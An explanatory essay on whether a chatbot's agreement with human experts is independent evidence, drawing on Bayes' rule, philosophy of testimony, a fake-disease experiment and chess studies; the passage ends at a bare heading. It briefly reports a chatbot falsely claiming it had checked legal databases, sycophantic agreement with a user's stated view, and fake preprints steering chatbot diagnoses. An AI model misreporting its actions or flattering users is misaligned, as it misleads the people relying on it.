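# How much an AI's verdict adds when it learned from the same sources as human experts and other models

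## What it means for an AI's opinion to be independent

People increasingly ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a claim is true. Often they already know what human experts think, and they treat the model's answer as one more opinion. Whether they should depends on where the answer came from. Models learn largely from text that people wrote, including experts, so a model's agreement with the experts may be an independent judgement or a repetition of their view. Philosophers and statisticians faced the same problem with human witnesses long before chatbots, and they developed most of the tools for handling it. In this report, a *verdict* is an AI system's stated answer on whether a claim is true, or on which answer is right. The *human consensus* is the view that most people competent on a question hold.

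A doctor examines a patient's scaly rash and diagnoses psoriasis. That evening the patient describes the rash to two chatbots from different companies, and both also say psoriasis. She may now have three opinions, or one opinion that has reached her three times. Consulting both a chatbot and a doctor is common. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults, and 58% of those who had used chatbots to learn about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, according to TechTarget's *42% of patients using AI for health don't follow up*. They used the chatbot first, but the problem is the same in either order. If the patient treats one piece of evidence as two because it arrived by two routes, she is *double counting*, and she can do this even when the doctor and both chatbots are excellent.

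### How a language model comes by a verdict

A company first trains a model on an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, scientific articles and forum posts. The training procedure compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model predicts well what people write. If nearly every dermatology text that describes silvery scales on the elbows goes on to mention psoriasis, the model will tend to produce "psoriasis" after such a description. It has learned the written part of the medical consensus, along with a good deal written by people who are not doctors.

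Tuning on human ratings comes next. People compare alternative answers to the same question, and the company trains the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. A rater who cannot tell whether a diagnosis is correct has to go by what she already believes, or by how well the answer reads. (Ratings can also push a model towards whatever view its user has expressed, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.)

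Training on checked answers doesn't have to involve anyone's opinion about the particular problem. The model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem or a piece of software, an automatic check such as a proof checker or the program's own tests marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers call the result of the check a *verifiable reward*. The method suits diagnosis poorly, because no program can test the diagnosis of a rash the way it can test software. A company can score a model automatically against the answer key of a medical examination, but doctors wrote the key, so the score still depends on their opinion.

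Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question. Software gives the model the pages it finds along with the question. The verdict can then depend on a page that wasn't in the training data, and on which pages the search engine chose.

### Bayes' rule and the weight of a second opinion

To say how much any of this matters, one needs a measure of what a piece of evidence is worth. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim h are the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. When new evidence E comes in:

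odds on h after E = odds on h before E × P(E | h) / P(E | not h)

The bar means "given that". The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the claim's probability unchanged if the ratio is 1.

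In *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for an MIT statistics course, Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through a screening test that is positive for 99% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99/0.02, or about 50. If 0.5% of the population has the disease, the odds that a randomly chosen person has it start at about 1 to 200. A positive test raises them to about 1 to 4, so the person is still probably healthy even though the evidence is strong.

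Orloff and Bloom multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence in an example about Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue. Using figures they do not vouch for, they give certain eye problems a ratio of 10 and an unusually flexible grip around the wrist a ratio of 9, so a person with both signs gets a factor of 90. Multiplying would be wrong if the second piece of evidence only repeated the first. Suppose a doctor notes the eye problem in the file and a nurse copies the note onto a second form. Multiplying 10 by 10 would give a factor of 100, but the factor should still be 10 because the copy adds no new evidence.

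The general rule avoids this. Let C be the fact that the human consensus favours h (for the patient, her doctor's diagnosis, in so far as most doctors would have given the same one). The probability of finding both C and an agreeing AI verdict, if h is true, is P(C | h) × P(AI says h | C, h), and the same holds with "not h" throughout. Bayes' rule therefore gives:

odds on h after both = prior odds × P(C | h) / P(C | not h) × P(AI says h | C, h) / P(AI says h | C, not h)

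This is true however the two opinions are related. Someone who already knows the consensus has already used the first fraction. All that the AI's agreement can add is in the last one:

**P(AI says h | C, h) / P(AI says h | C, not h)**

On questions where the experts agree, how often does the AI give the same answer when they are right, and how often does it do so when they are wrong?

If the AI merely repeats C, it gives the experts' answer whether they are right or wrong. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the AI's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of an AI that repeats the consensus 80% of the time, if its lapses are unrelated to the truth, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8. The AI's agreement is evidence for the consensus only if the AI is less likely to agree with the experts when they are wrong. Suppose it agrees with them in 95% of the cases where they are right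 and in 50% of the cases where they are wrong. The ratio is then 1.9, and a person who was 90% confident based on the consensus (odds of 9 to 1) moves to odds of about 17 to 1, or 94%.

It is easy to use P(AI says h | h) / P(AI says h | not h) here by mistake. This ratio leaves out C, so it measures how accurate the AI is on its own, roughly as an examination score does. If a profession answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model always copies its answers, the model also scores 95%, and its stand-alone ratio is 19. But someone who already knows what the profession thinks learns nothing from the model's agreement. High accuracy is a good reason to consult a model when no expert is available, but it doesn't determine how much the model adds to an expert's opinion.

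### Why independent opinions still agree

Competent people's opinions help predict each other, even if the people have never met. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer logic problems correctly five times in six. Each is wrong on only a sixth of the problems, so they disagree on at most a third of them, and Beth's answer is a good guide to Chad's. Independence between opinions therefore should not require that one tell you nothing about the other, as with separate tosses of a fair coin. By that standard, the better two sources were, the less independent they would be.

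Orloff and Bloom describe a drawer with five dice, of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. Before the first roll, the chance that the second will show 11 is about 2.7%. If the first roll shows 7, the chance rises to about 3.7%, because a 7 rules out the 4- and 6-sided dice. The rolls are correlated only because both depend on the same unknown die. Once the die is known, the first roll doesn't help predict the second.

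Two opinions about a claim are *conditionally independent* if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one opinion doesn't change the probability of the other. They can still agree often, as long as each source's accuracy explains the agreement. An opinion is *dependent* if we can predict it at least partly from opinions we already know, beyond what accuracy explains.

Barnett uses the two students to put numbers on the difference. An onlooker who cannot do the problem, and has no leaning either way, sees that Beth answered p. His confidence in p should be 5/6, or 0.83. Then he sees that Chad also answered p. If Chad worked independently, the chance that both students are right is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Since they agree, one of these has happened, and the first is 25 times as probable, so his confidence should rise to 25/26, or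 0.96. Each independent answer multiplies the odds on p by 5. If Chad copied Beth's answer without looking at the problem, his answer leaves the odds unchanged, and confidence stays at 0.83.

Other cases fall between those figures. Barnett also considers students who never copy but share a teacher, one who explains some topics well and others confusingly, so the class tends to get the same problems wrong. Suppose half the problems come from well-taught topics, where every student succeeds, and half from badly taught ones, where each student succeeds two times in three. Each student is still right five times in six overall. But both are right on 13 problems in 18 and both wrong on 1 in 18, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 13 to 1, a confidence of 0.93. Chad's answer has multiplied the odds by 2.6 instead of 5.

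Suppose the patient wants to know only whether she has psoriasis and starts with even odds. Her doctor and two chatbots are each right five times in six, and all three say she has it. If their opinions are conditionally independent, the odds that they are right are 125 to 1, so the chance of error is less than 1%. If both chatbots only repeat what the doctor has said, the odds are 5 to 1 and the chance of error is still one in six. To work out where her case falls between these extremes, she needs a ratio for each chatbot. The second chatbot's ratio has to account for both the doctor and the first chatbot, so it depends partly on how likely the second was to say psoriasis if the other two had both said so wrongly.

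### Shared evidence, shared background, direct communication

What it means for an AI's opinion to be independent depends on what could link it to other opinions. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a hospital patient awaiting a diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results (shared evidence) or had similar training (shared background), or one may have told the other what he thinks (direct communication). Any of these can make the doctors agree more often than their accuracy explains, so the patient cannot tell from how often they agree which link is responsible. But the links have different effects when circumstances change. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, doctors who rely on the same results will both be wrong, however differently they were trained. A repeat test at another laboratory would expose that mistake,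 but it would not correct a gap in what both doctors learned at medical school.

Chatbots that draw on the same evidence can repeat the same error. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before journal review. According to Library Learning Space (2026), people who then typed sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids into a range of popular chatbots could get bixonimania as the answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that ChatGPT was one of those chatbots. If two of them gave a user this answer, both would be repeating one team's invention, so the answers would not count as two independent opinions. It hardly matters for that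 count whether the fake studies reached a chatbot through its training or through a web search.

Checking an AI's answer against other online sources may not help either. TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources* reports a survey of more than 2,000 patients by the medical publisher Merck Manuals, in which 39% of those who use AI for health information said they compare it with other online platforms such as Google. A search for "bixonimania" could have led to the same two papers. People seem to be bad at allowing for this. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people failed to see how redundant two reports become when both rest on the same evidence, though they judged the effect of a shared background somewhat better.

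Sources with a shared background can agree without relying on any single document, because they acquired their strengths and weaknesses in the same way, like the students with one teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points to religious, political and even philosophical beliefs that go with growing up in a certain region or attending a certain school, and suggests that agreement among people who share such a background may count for less. In the case of AI, suppose that most published descriptions of psoriasis come from patients with light skin, on which the disease looks different than it does on dark skin. Two companies that train their models separately, but on much the same textbooks and websites, will then tend to produce models that misjudge the same dark-skinned patients. A doctor who learned from those textbooks may make the same mistakes and so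 agree with both models.

A user can herself create the dependence that comes from direct communication. If a patient writes, "My doctor says this is psoriasis. Do you agree?", the chatbot bases its answer partly on the doctor's opinion. She might then paste that answer into a second chatbot and ask for a check. Each reply could still add something, as a colleague who reads over a diagnosis sometimes catches an error, and Pilditch and colleagues even calculate cases in which dependent reports are more informative than independent ones. But how much a reply adds depends on how often the chatbot would have objected if the doctor had been wrong, and a chatbot that tends to agree with the view it is given will object less often. The patient can prevent this kind of dependence by starting a new conversation with each chatbot and describing the rash without naming the diagnosis. These steps do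 not remove the dependence that comes from a shared background, and neither does trying another chatbot, which has probably learned from much the same textbooks.

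## The view that an AI's agreement repeats the consensus

On this view, someone who already knows what the experts think should be no more confident after a chatbot agrees with them, however accurate the chatbot is, because it would have given the experts' answer whether that answer was right or wrong. Philosophers developed this argument for people who follow or copy others, and it applies to language models with few changes.

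### The guru and his followers

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. He describes a case in which it would be a mistake to count how many other experts side with each. A guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, so each of them is exactly as reliable as he is, but once the layperson knows what the guru thinks, a thousand agreeing followers give her no further reason to believe it. In a variant that looks more like a language model's situation, the followers have no single leader and adopt whatever a small elite of opinion-makers agrees on.

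A rule that gives some weight to every reliable person's opinion cannot handle these cases. Goldman's example is Lehrer and Wagner's 1981 model, which gives a positive weight to anyone who does better than a random device. Under this rule, each new follower moves the layperson further towards the guru's view. A patient reasons in much the same way if they think a chatbot's agreement must be worth something because chatbots are usually right.

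Goldman replaces the rule with a comparison of two probabilities. Call the guru X and the follower Y. Y's belief in a claim H adds support to X's only if

**P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)**

If X is the human consensus and Y is the AI, this condition requires the conditional likelihood ratio from the previous section to be above 1. If the two probabilities are equal, Y is a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. The guru's blind followers are non-discriminating reflectors, and so is the AI in the previous section that repeats the consensus 80% of the time and whose lapses are unrelated to the truth.

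Y can pass the test in two ways. He may reach his belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does. Or he may start from X's reasons and look for objections X never considered, and so would sometimes catch X's mistake if X had made one. A language model has not observed the diseases it describes or run its own experiments on them, so it seems unable to pass in the first way. Much of the dispute is about whether it ever passes in the second way or only reproduces objections that experts have already written down.

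The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who doesn't know how two opinions are related may treat them as independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often owe their opinions to the same third parties, even when they haven't influenced each other. His objection seems even more reasonable for a chatbot, since everyone knows that it learned from text written by experts, among others.

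Philosophers who agree on little else about disagreement accept the general principle. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, defends a limited version of the view that a trusted adviser's disagreement should move us. In the published version, which Barnett quotes, he writes that a further opinion should do so "only to the extent that one counts it as independent" from opinions already taken into account, and he calls this "completely uncontroversial". Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, writes from the opposite side of that debate and says that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". (It has since become controversial: the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that dependent opinions usually do add support.)

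### Dependence without copying

Barnett's account of dependence explains why a chatbot can be compared to a follower of the patient's dermatologist even though the two have never communicated. He proposes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the second could be rationally certain, in advance, of what the first would be. The two opinions together are then worth exactly as much as the second alone. "In advance" means setting aside what the first opinion actually was, since otherwise any opinion we had already heard would count as predictable. Whether an opinion is predictable depends on what the person predicting it knows, so a dermatologist may be certain in advance of a chatbot's verdict on a rash when the patient could not predict it.

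Barnett's main example is about determining the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on a chicken's head movements, while millions of other people use one based on its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, and all the others judge it male. An onlooker who cannot tell the sex should think the two answers equally likely. Since the methods are equally reliable, chickens that only the first gets wrong must be about as common as chickens that only the second gets wrong. Without Dawn's verdict, the chicken is 90% likely to be male, whether one person or a million people judge it male by its strut.

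Even if these people had all discovered the strut method separately, their judgements would together be worth only one, because anyone who knew the method could predict that they would agree. Similarly, suppose that dermatologists and a language model both diagnose rashes by looking for silvery scales on the elbows. If both always apply this rule correctly, the model will agree with the dermatologists on every rash, including those for which the rule is wrong.

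This argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody slips. Doctors get tired and overlook things, and applying the same rule a second time can catch a slip even though it can't correct the rule. That gives the patient a good reason to want a second opinion on her own doctor's diagnosis, but a much weaker reason to want one on the consensus of dermatologists, whose individual slips largely cancel out.

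### A model that reports the majority view

Barnett also describes a case in which an opinion depends on a group. Anna, Beth and Chad work on a logic problem independently, and Dawn adopts whichever answer is most popular among them. Anyone who has seen the other three answers learns nothing from Dawn's, even though she may well be the most reliable of the four and nobody could predict her answer for certain from just one of theirs.

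Suppose a language model gives whatever answer most of the experts give. To see what its agreement is worth, take three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A user with no prior leaning asks them whether a claim h is true. Two say yes and one says no. Each yes multiplies the odds on h by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the no divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4 × 4 / 4, or 4 to 1, so the user should be 80% confident that h is true.

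She then asks the model, and its answer is that h is true. The majority of three such experts is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The model is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any of the experts it learned from. If she treats it as a fourth independent source, she multiplies her odds by 0.896/0.104, or about 8.6, which raises them to about 34 to 1 and her confidence to 97%.

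She should still be 80% confident in h, because after a two-to-one vote for h the model was certain to output h, whether or not h is true. Her mistake was to use the model's average accuracy on a question she knows is harder than average. The model is right 98.5% of the time on the 52% of questions where the experts are unanimous, but only 80% of the time on the 48% where they split, as they did here. About twenty of every hundred claims with a split like this one will be false, while she expects about three.

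Real models are not this regular, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The same question can get different answers, and a model sometimes contradicts a consensus that is stated plainly in its training text. Barnett's noisy-copying case shows why this randomness doesn't imply any independence. Chad rolls a die. If he gets a six, he writes down the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. His answers are no longer predictable, and if Beth is reliable enough he is still right more often than not. But his answer carries information only about Beth's answer, which the onlooker already knows, and the die, which has nothing to do with logic.

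In another of Barnett's cases, Chad flips a coin to decide whether to copy Anna or Beth, and again anyone who has seen their answers learns nothing from his. A language model might do something similar if it gave each answer about as often as that answer appears in its training text. The table applies both kinds of randomness to the three experts, who again voted two to one for h.

| How the model answers | How often it is right | User's confidence in h if the model says "true" and she treats it as independent | The same, if the model says "false" | Correct confidence in h |
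|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority view | 89.6% | 97% | (cannot happen) | 80% |
| Gives the majority view 90% of the time, the opposite otherwise | 81.7% | 95% | 47% | 80% |
| Copies one of the three experts at random | 80% | 94% | 50% | 80% |

The fourth column matters as much as the third, because a noisy copier's dissent from the majority is no more informative than its agreement. A user who takes the dissent seriously may abandon a claim that is 80% likely to be true. Repeating the question doesn't help either. If a model that copies an expert at random says "true" in seven conversations out of ten, the user has only a rough estimate of a two-to-one split she already knew about.

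How much the user learns from the experts and from the model depends on which she consults first. Barnett compares a copied opinion to a photocopy, which is no use to someone who has the original, though the original may still be useful to someone who has the photocopy. If the user starts with the model that always gives the majority view, she should be 89.6% confident in its answer. Her confidence should rise to 98.5% if she then finds that the experts were unanimous, and fall to 80% if she finds that they split. If she starts with the experts, the model's answer should not change her confidence.

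### Language models as cultural technologies

Several researchers have argued that language models, like Dawn and Chad, pass on what people already know. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. They describe the models as "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, after the picture format that saves space by discarding detail. In their account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing, through software, with thousands of earlier applicants. By the same reasoning, the patient who asks about her rash is dealing with the people who wrote about rashes, and her doctor learned from some of them too.

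Gopnik had helped to develop the idea in an earlier paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), which concluded that language models can help people acquire existing knowledge more efficiently but are not innovators themselves. Farrell and Shalizi, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, restated the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

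In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. This is what one would expect if larger models are better at reproducing what people write, including their mistakes. But the result is dated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than the earlier GPT-3.5 before it was tuned on human ratings, and much better afterwards. The test also doesn't quite measure whether models repeat experts, since experts reject most of the misconceptions in it.

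Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even entirely new text may have a meaning that derives wholly from human writing. This argument, which takes up the first half of their paper, answers the objection that a library contains only what people have put into it, while a language model produces sentences nobody has written before. In the second half, they raise a difficulty for their view. Models sometimes invent a new name and use it for a new thing, which would be easier to explain if they had beliefs and intentions of a limited kind.

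The weight of an AI's verdict does not depend on whether the AI believes anything. A thermometer's reading can be good evidence although it has no beliefs, while the agreement of a guru's followers is worthless although they believe what they say. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) assumes that present AI systems probably have no mental states, but proposes that philosophers treat them as if they were human witnesses whenever this helps to answer a question about relying on them. He notes that a layperson who must choose between two AI systems is in almost the same position as Goldman's layperson with two experts. If so, one can apply the test for followers to a chatbot without first settling whether it has beliefs.

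Of these writers, Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, comes closest to saying outright that a chatbot's agreement repeats what people have said. He argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world that the discourse is about. A chatbot trained on everything people have written about chess may play a decent game for a while, then make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus also considers how people usually decide whether to believe what they read. One method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them says, but he thinks consulting several chatbots is hardly better than consulting one. He also asks why someone who is going to consult a range of traditional sources anyway should bother with a chatbot.

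Some of his evidence is out of date. He cites two American lawyers who submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not do in 2023. Many chatbots can now look things up. This weakens his position less than one might expect, because most of what they find was also written by humans.

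A more serious gap in Magnus's argument is that a chatbot with only a model of discourse may still be less likely to agree with the experts when they are wrong, because discourse contains test results, case reports and descriptions of failed treatments as well as the experts' conclusions. Magnus discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on written records of Othello games and found strong evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training text mixes such records with everything else, including Shakespeare's *Othello*, so any model of the game is only a part of its model of discourse. That is a fair reason to expect a chatbot to play badly, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's answers carry no information beyond what people have concluded about the game.

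### What the view has to assume

The claim that agreement adds nothing depends partly on what the user knows. The user in the example knew how all three experts had voted, but the patient with the rash knows only what one dermatologist said. A model that reports the majority view would give her new evidence about what other dermatologists would say. Farrell and colleagues' comparison with markets supports this. A price may reflect only what buyers and sellers know and still inform each of them, because no single trader knows what all the others know. One can therefore accept that language models are cultural technologies but deny that their verdicts are redundant for most people who ask. The repetition view is strongest when everyone already knows the consensus. Everyone knows the experts agree that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, so a chatbot's agreement should not make anyone more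 confident of it.

The second assumption is that the model has no other source, or at least none that bears on whether the experts are right. This is easier to doubt now that companies also train models on verifiable rewards. Even Farrell and colleagues allow that models might find patterns in human writing that no individual has noticed. But as Chad's die shows, a further source helps only if it makes the model less likely to agree with the experts on the questions they get wrong.

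The repetition view can be good advice even if it is only approximately true. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on 95% of the questions they get right and 90% of those they get wrong. The model isn't a non-discriminating reflector, so its agreement is evidence. But the likelihood ratio is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise the confidence of the user with the three experts from 80% to just under 81%.

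## The view that a dependent verdict can still add support

A person can accept that a language model learned only from human experts and still think its agreement should make her more confident. Her reason might be that people who rely on an expert often check what the expert said, or that the model learned from thousands of experts and she has heard only one.

### Followers who check

In Goldman's example, followers believe whatever their guru believes. Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, argues that sensible people instead rely on an expert in a way she calls *autonomous*. They assess the expert's reliability, watch for evidence against what the expert tells them, and compare the claim with what they already believe.

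Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate Lackey's argument with a man with coeliac disease who falls ill after eating a pizza. Two food analysts examine a sample, and Catarina finds traces of gluten while Daniel finds none. Abigail, a third analyst, wasn't present, but she knows Catarina's work and sides with her. Abigail's belief rests entirely on Catarina's word. Lackey thinks it still adds support, because Abigail would have objected if the result had clashed with what she knows about food analysis. Lackey agrees that someone who only repeats another's verdict would add nothing, but she says that such a person isn't reasoning as an expert.

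Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, had already attacked Goldman's principle on other grounds, arguing that a follower who knows nothing about the question may still be a good judge of whom to follow. Suppose a listener thinks a weather forecaster is equally likely to be competent or a fraud, where competent forecasters are right 90% of the time and frauds half the time. The listener had put the chance of rain at 50%, so when the forecaster predicts rain, his confidence should rise to 70%. Then he learns that his neighbour believes the forecast. She cannot predict the weather herself, but over the years she has trusted nine in ten competent forecasters and only three in ten frauds. Her trust makes it 75% likely that this forecaster is competent, so the listener's confidence in rain should rise to 80%. More neighbours like her could raise it further, but never above 90%, because their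 trust is evidence only about whether the forecaster is competent, and even competent forecasters are wrong 10% of the time.

From the listener's position, the neighbour is more likely to believe a true forecast than a false one, because true forecasts come more often from competent forecasters. So she isn't, strictly speaking, one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. Coady's objection therefore counts against the claim that dependent opinions never add support, but not against Goldman's comparison of probabilities.

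Barnett makes a similar reply to Lackey. On his account, an opinion is dependent to the extent that one could have predicted it, and checking counts because it could have ended in disagreement. In the earlier example, Beth is right five times in six, and Chad looks over her answer before copying it. If Chad has an even chance of catching any mistake and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement doubles the odds that Beth is right and raises an onlooker's confidence from 83% to 91%. If he never changes an answer, confidence stays at 83%, however careful he seems.

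Chad might instead check Beth's general reliability before copying her. His agreement then adds support by showing the onlooker that he found her reliable, unless the onlooker already knows that he trusts her. In that case, Barnett points out, the onlooker would have just as much reason to believe Beth if Chad fell ill and missed the exam.

This matters for the best-known application of Coady's argument, which concerns climate change. Alexandra (2014) explains in a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*, that climate scientists are good judges of one another's expertise. A layperson therefore has reason to side with the large majority who accept human-caused climate change, even if most of them rely on a few colleagues' work. That seems right, but once she knows that the profession trusts those colleagues, one more scientist's agreement gives her very little further evidence.

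### What remains in dispute

Lackey and Barnett disagree partly about what "dependent" means. Lackey counts Abigail's belief as completely dependent because it rests only on Catarina's word, while Barnett would call it partly independent if nobody could be sure that Abigail would agree with Catarina. They still differ about careful experts who all apply the same method without mistakes, like the people who judge chickens by their strut. Barnett counts their agreement as a single judgement, and it's hard to see what the other experts could add to the first, even though they are just as rational.

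There is also no general proof that more independent experts are more reliable. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered one in 2020, but it assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that because dependent experts agree more often overall, this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If we instead assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is false, the result reverses. Wright also describes two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis. By explaining their reasons to each other, they may both reach the truth when neither could have alone, which would make their opinions both more dependent and more reliable.

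The key question is therefore whether the extra agreement falls on true claims or false ones, which philosophers have rarely tried to measure. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that in a related debate, over whether a majority among philosophers is evidence, neither side had estimated how much dependence harms a group's competence.

Alexandra accepts Coady's argument about experts but rejects his attempt to extend it to rumours. Coady reasons that people pass on only the rumours they find plausible, so a widespread rumour has survived many checks. Alexandra replies that a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, as medieval anti-Semites did when they repeated the blood libel. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, according to research that began in the 1940s. But in a workplace, the people who spread a rumour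 have a stake in its truth, some of them know the facts, and everyone knows whose word to trust. Much of the text that language models learn from has been through a similar filter, with the same weakness. Articles in a dermatology journal come closer to meeting the workplace conditions than a forum thread about miracle diets does.

### What would count as checking in a language model

A model has little opportunity to check claims while training on text, because training makes the same kind of adjustment whether a passage is right or wrong. If every textbook contains a mistake and no one has questioned it in writing, the model will learn the mistake. Companies vet sources to some extent when they filter out spam and favour books and journals. But if a patient already considers dermatology textbooks reputable, learning that a technology company agrees adds no support for the model's verdict.

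There is a better case that a model checks claims when it answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and some look up sources as they go. Given a diagnosis of psoriasis, such a model may list the expected signs and compare them with the patient's description. The test is still how often this process ends in an objection, so a model that writes a page of scrutiny but always endorses the doctor is no better a check than the Chad who never changes an answer.

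Researchers could measure how much support a model's agreement adds by using old cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis. They could show the model the first doctor's diagnosis in 100 cases where she was right and 100 where she was wrong. If the model accepts 95 of the correct diagnoses and 60 of the incorrect ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. That agreement should raise a patient's confidence in her doctor's diagnosis from 80% to 86%. Later tests expose one doctor's mistakes much more readily than mistakes the whole profession is making now, so it is easier to show that a model can catch individual doctors' errors than to show that it can catch errors in the consensus.

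### A user who has heard one expert out of three

A model that does no checking of its own can still give the user new information, because she has rarely heard from everyone it learned from. In the earlier example, three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, and the model always gives their majority view. When the user knew all three votes, the model's verdict added nothing. Suppose instead that she has heard only one expert, who says that h is true, so her confidence in h is 80%. The model's verdict is also that h is true.

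If h is true, the model agrees with this expert unless both of the others are wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If h is false, the model agrees if at least one of the others is also wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.36, or about 2.7, so her odds go from 4 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1, a confidence of 91%. If she had mistakenly treated the model as an independent source that is right 89.6% of the time, she would have reached 97%.

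If the model had said that h is false, she could have inferred that both of the other experts voted against h. Her confidence should then fall to 20%, but the calculation that treats the verdicts as independent gives 32%. Assuming independence therefore makes her trust the model's agreement too much and its disagreement too little. The expert she heard is one of the three voters, so his vote makes the model more likely to agree with him, and its disagreement is stronger evidence because it occurs despite his vote.

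| Whose view the model gives | How often it is right | Confidence in the expert's answer if the model agrees | The same, if she treats the model as independent | Confidence in the expert's answer if the model disagrees | The same, if she treats the model as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert she heard | 80% | 80% | 94% | (cannot happen) | (cannot happen) |
| The majority of three independent experts | 89.6% | 91% | 97% | 20% | 32% |
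| The majority of eleven independent experts | 98.8% | 99% | 99.7% | 3% | 5% |
| The majority of a large profession with one textbook | 90% | 90% | 97% | 10% | 31% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. All the experts follow one textbook, which is right on 90% of questions, but each expert slips on one question in eight and gives the other answer. Each expert is still right 80% of the time. In a large profession the slips cancel out, so the majority view matches the textbook. The user should therefore be 90% confident in whatever the model says, whether or not her expert agrees. A model that learned from ten times as many experts would do no better.

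### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The majority view in the second row is right more often than any of the three experts. Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the same effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models only on records of online games, in one case using only games by weak amateurs rated 1,000 or below. A model trained this way assigns a probability to each possible next move, roughly the share of such players who would choose it. Picking moves at random in those proportions makes the model play like a weak player. The researchers instead had it pick the most probable move almost every time. Weak players make many blunders, but not all the same ones, so their most common choice in a position is often decent. With this method, the model reached a rating of about 1,500, well above any player whose games it had learned from.

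The method cannot remove a mistake that most of the players share. If six in ten players fall into a trap, the mistaken move is the most probable one, so the model will make it nearly every time, while a randomly chosen player would avoid it four times in ten.

A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay those players, which they attribute to too little variety in the games. If they are right, averaging experts' judgments helps less when the experts make few separate mistakes or have learned to make the same ones. This is a reason not to expect a model that learned dermatology from dermatologists to show a jump like the one in chess.

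In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) followed up the chess result with simulated experts who each wrote about what they knew. Besides averaging, they describe another way a model can surpass its sources, which is to rely on different experts for different subjects. This may matter more to the patient, because specialists write most of the literature on rare rashes. A chatbot's verdict on one may therefore reflect the specialists' view when her own doctor is a generalist. However, both experiments used models that only imitate, while companies tune their chatbots further, which can change which answers they favour.

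### Two friends and a weather forecast

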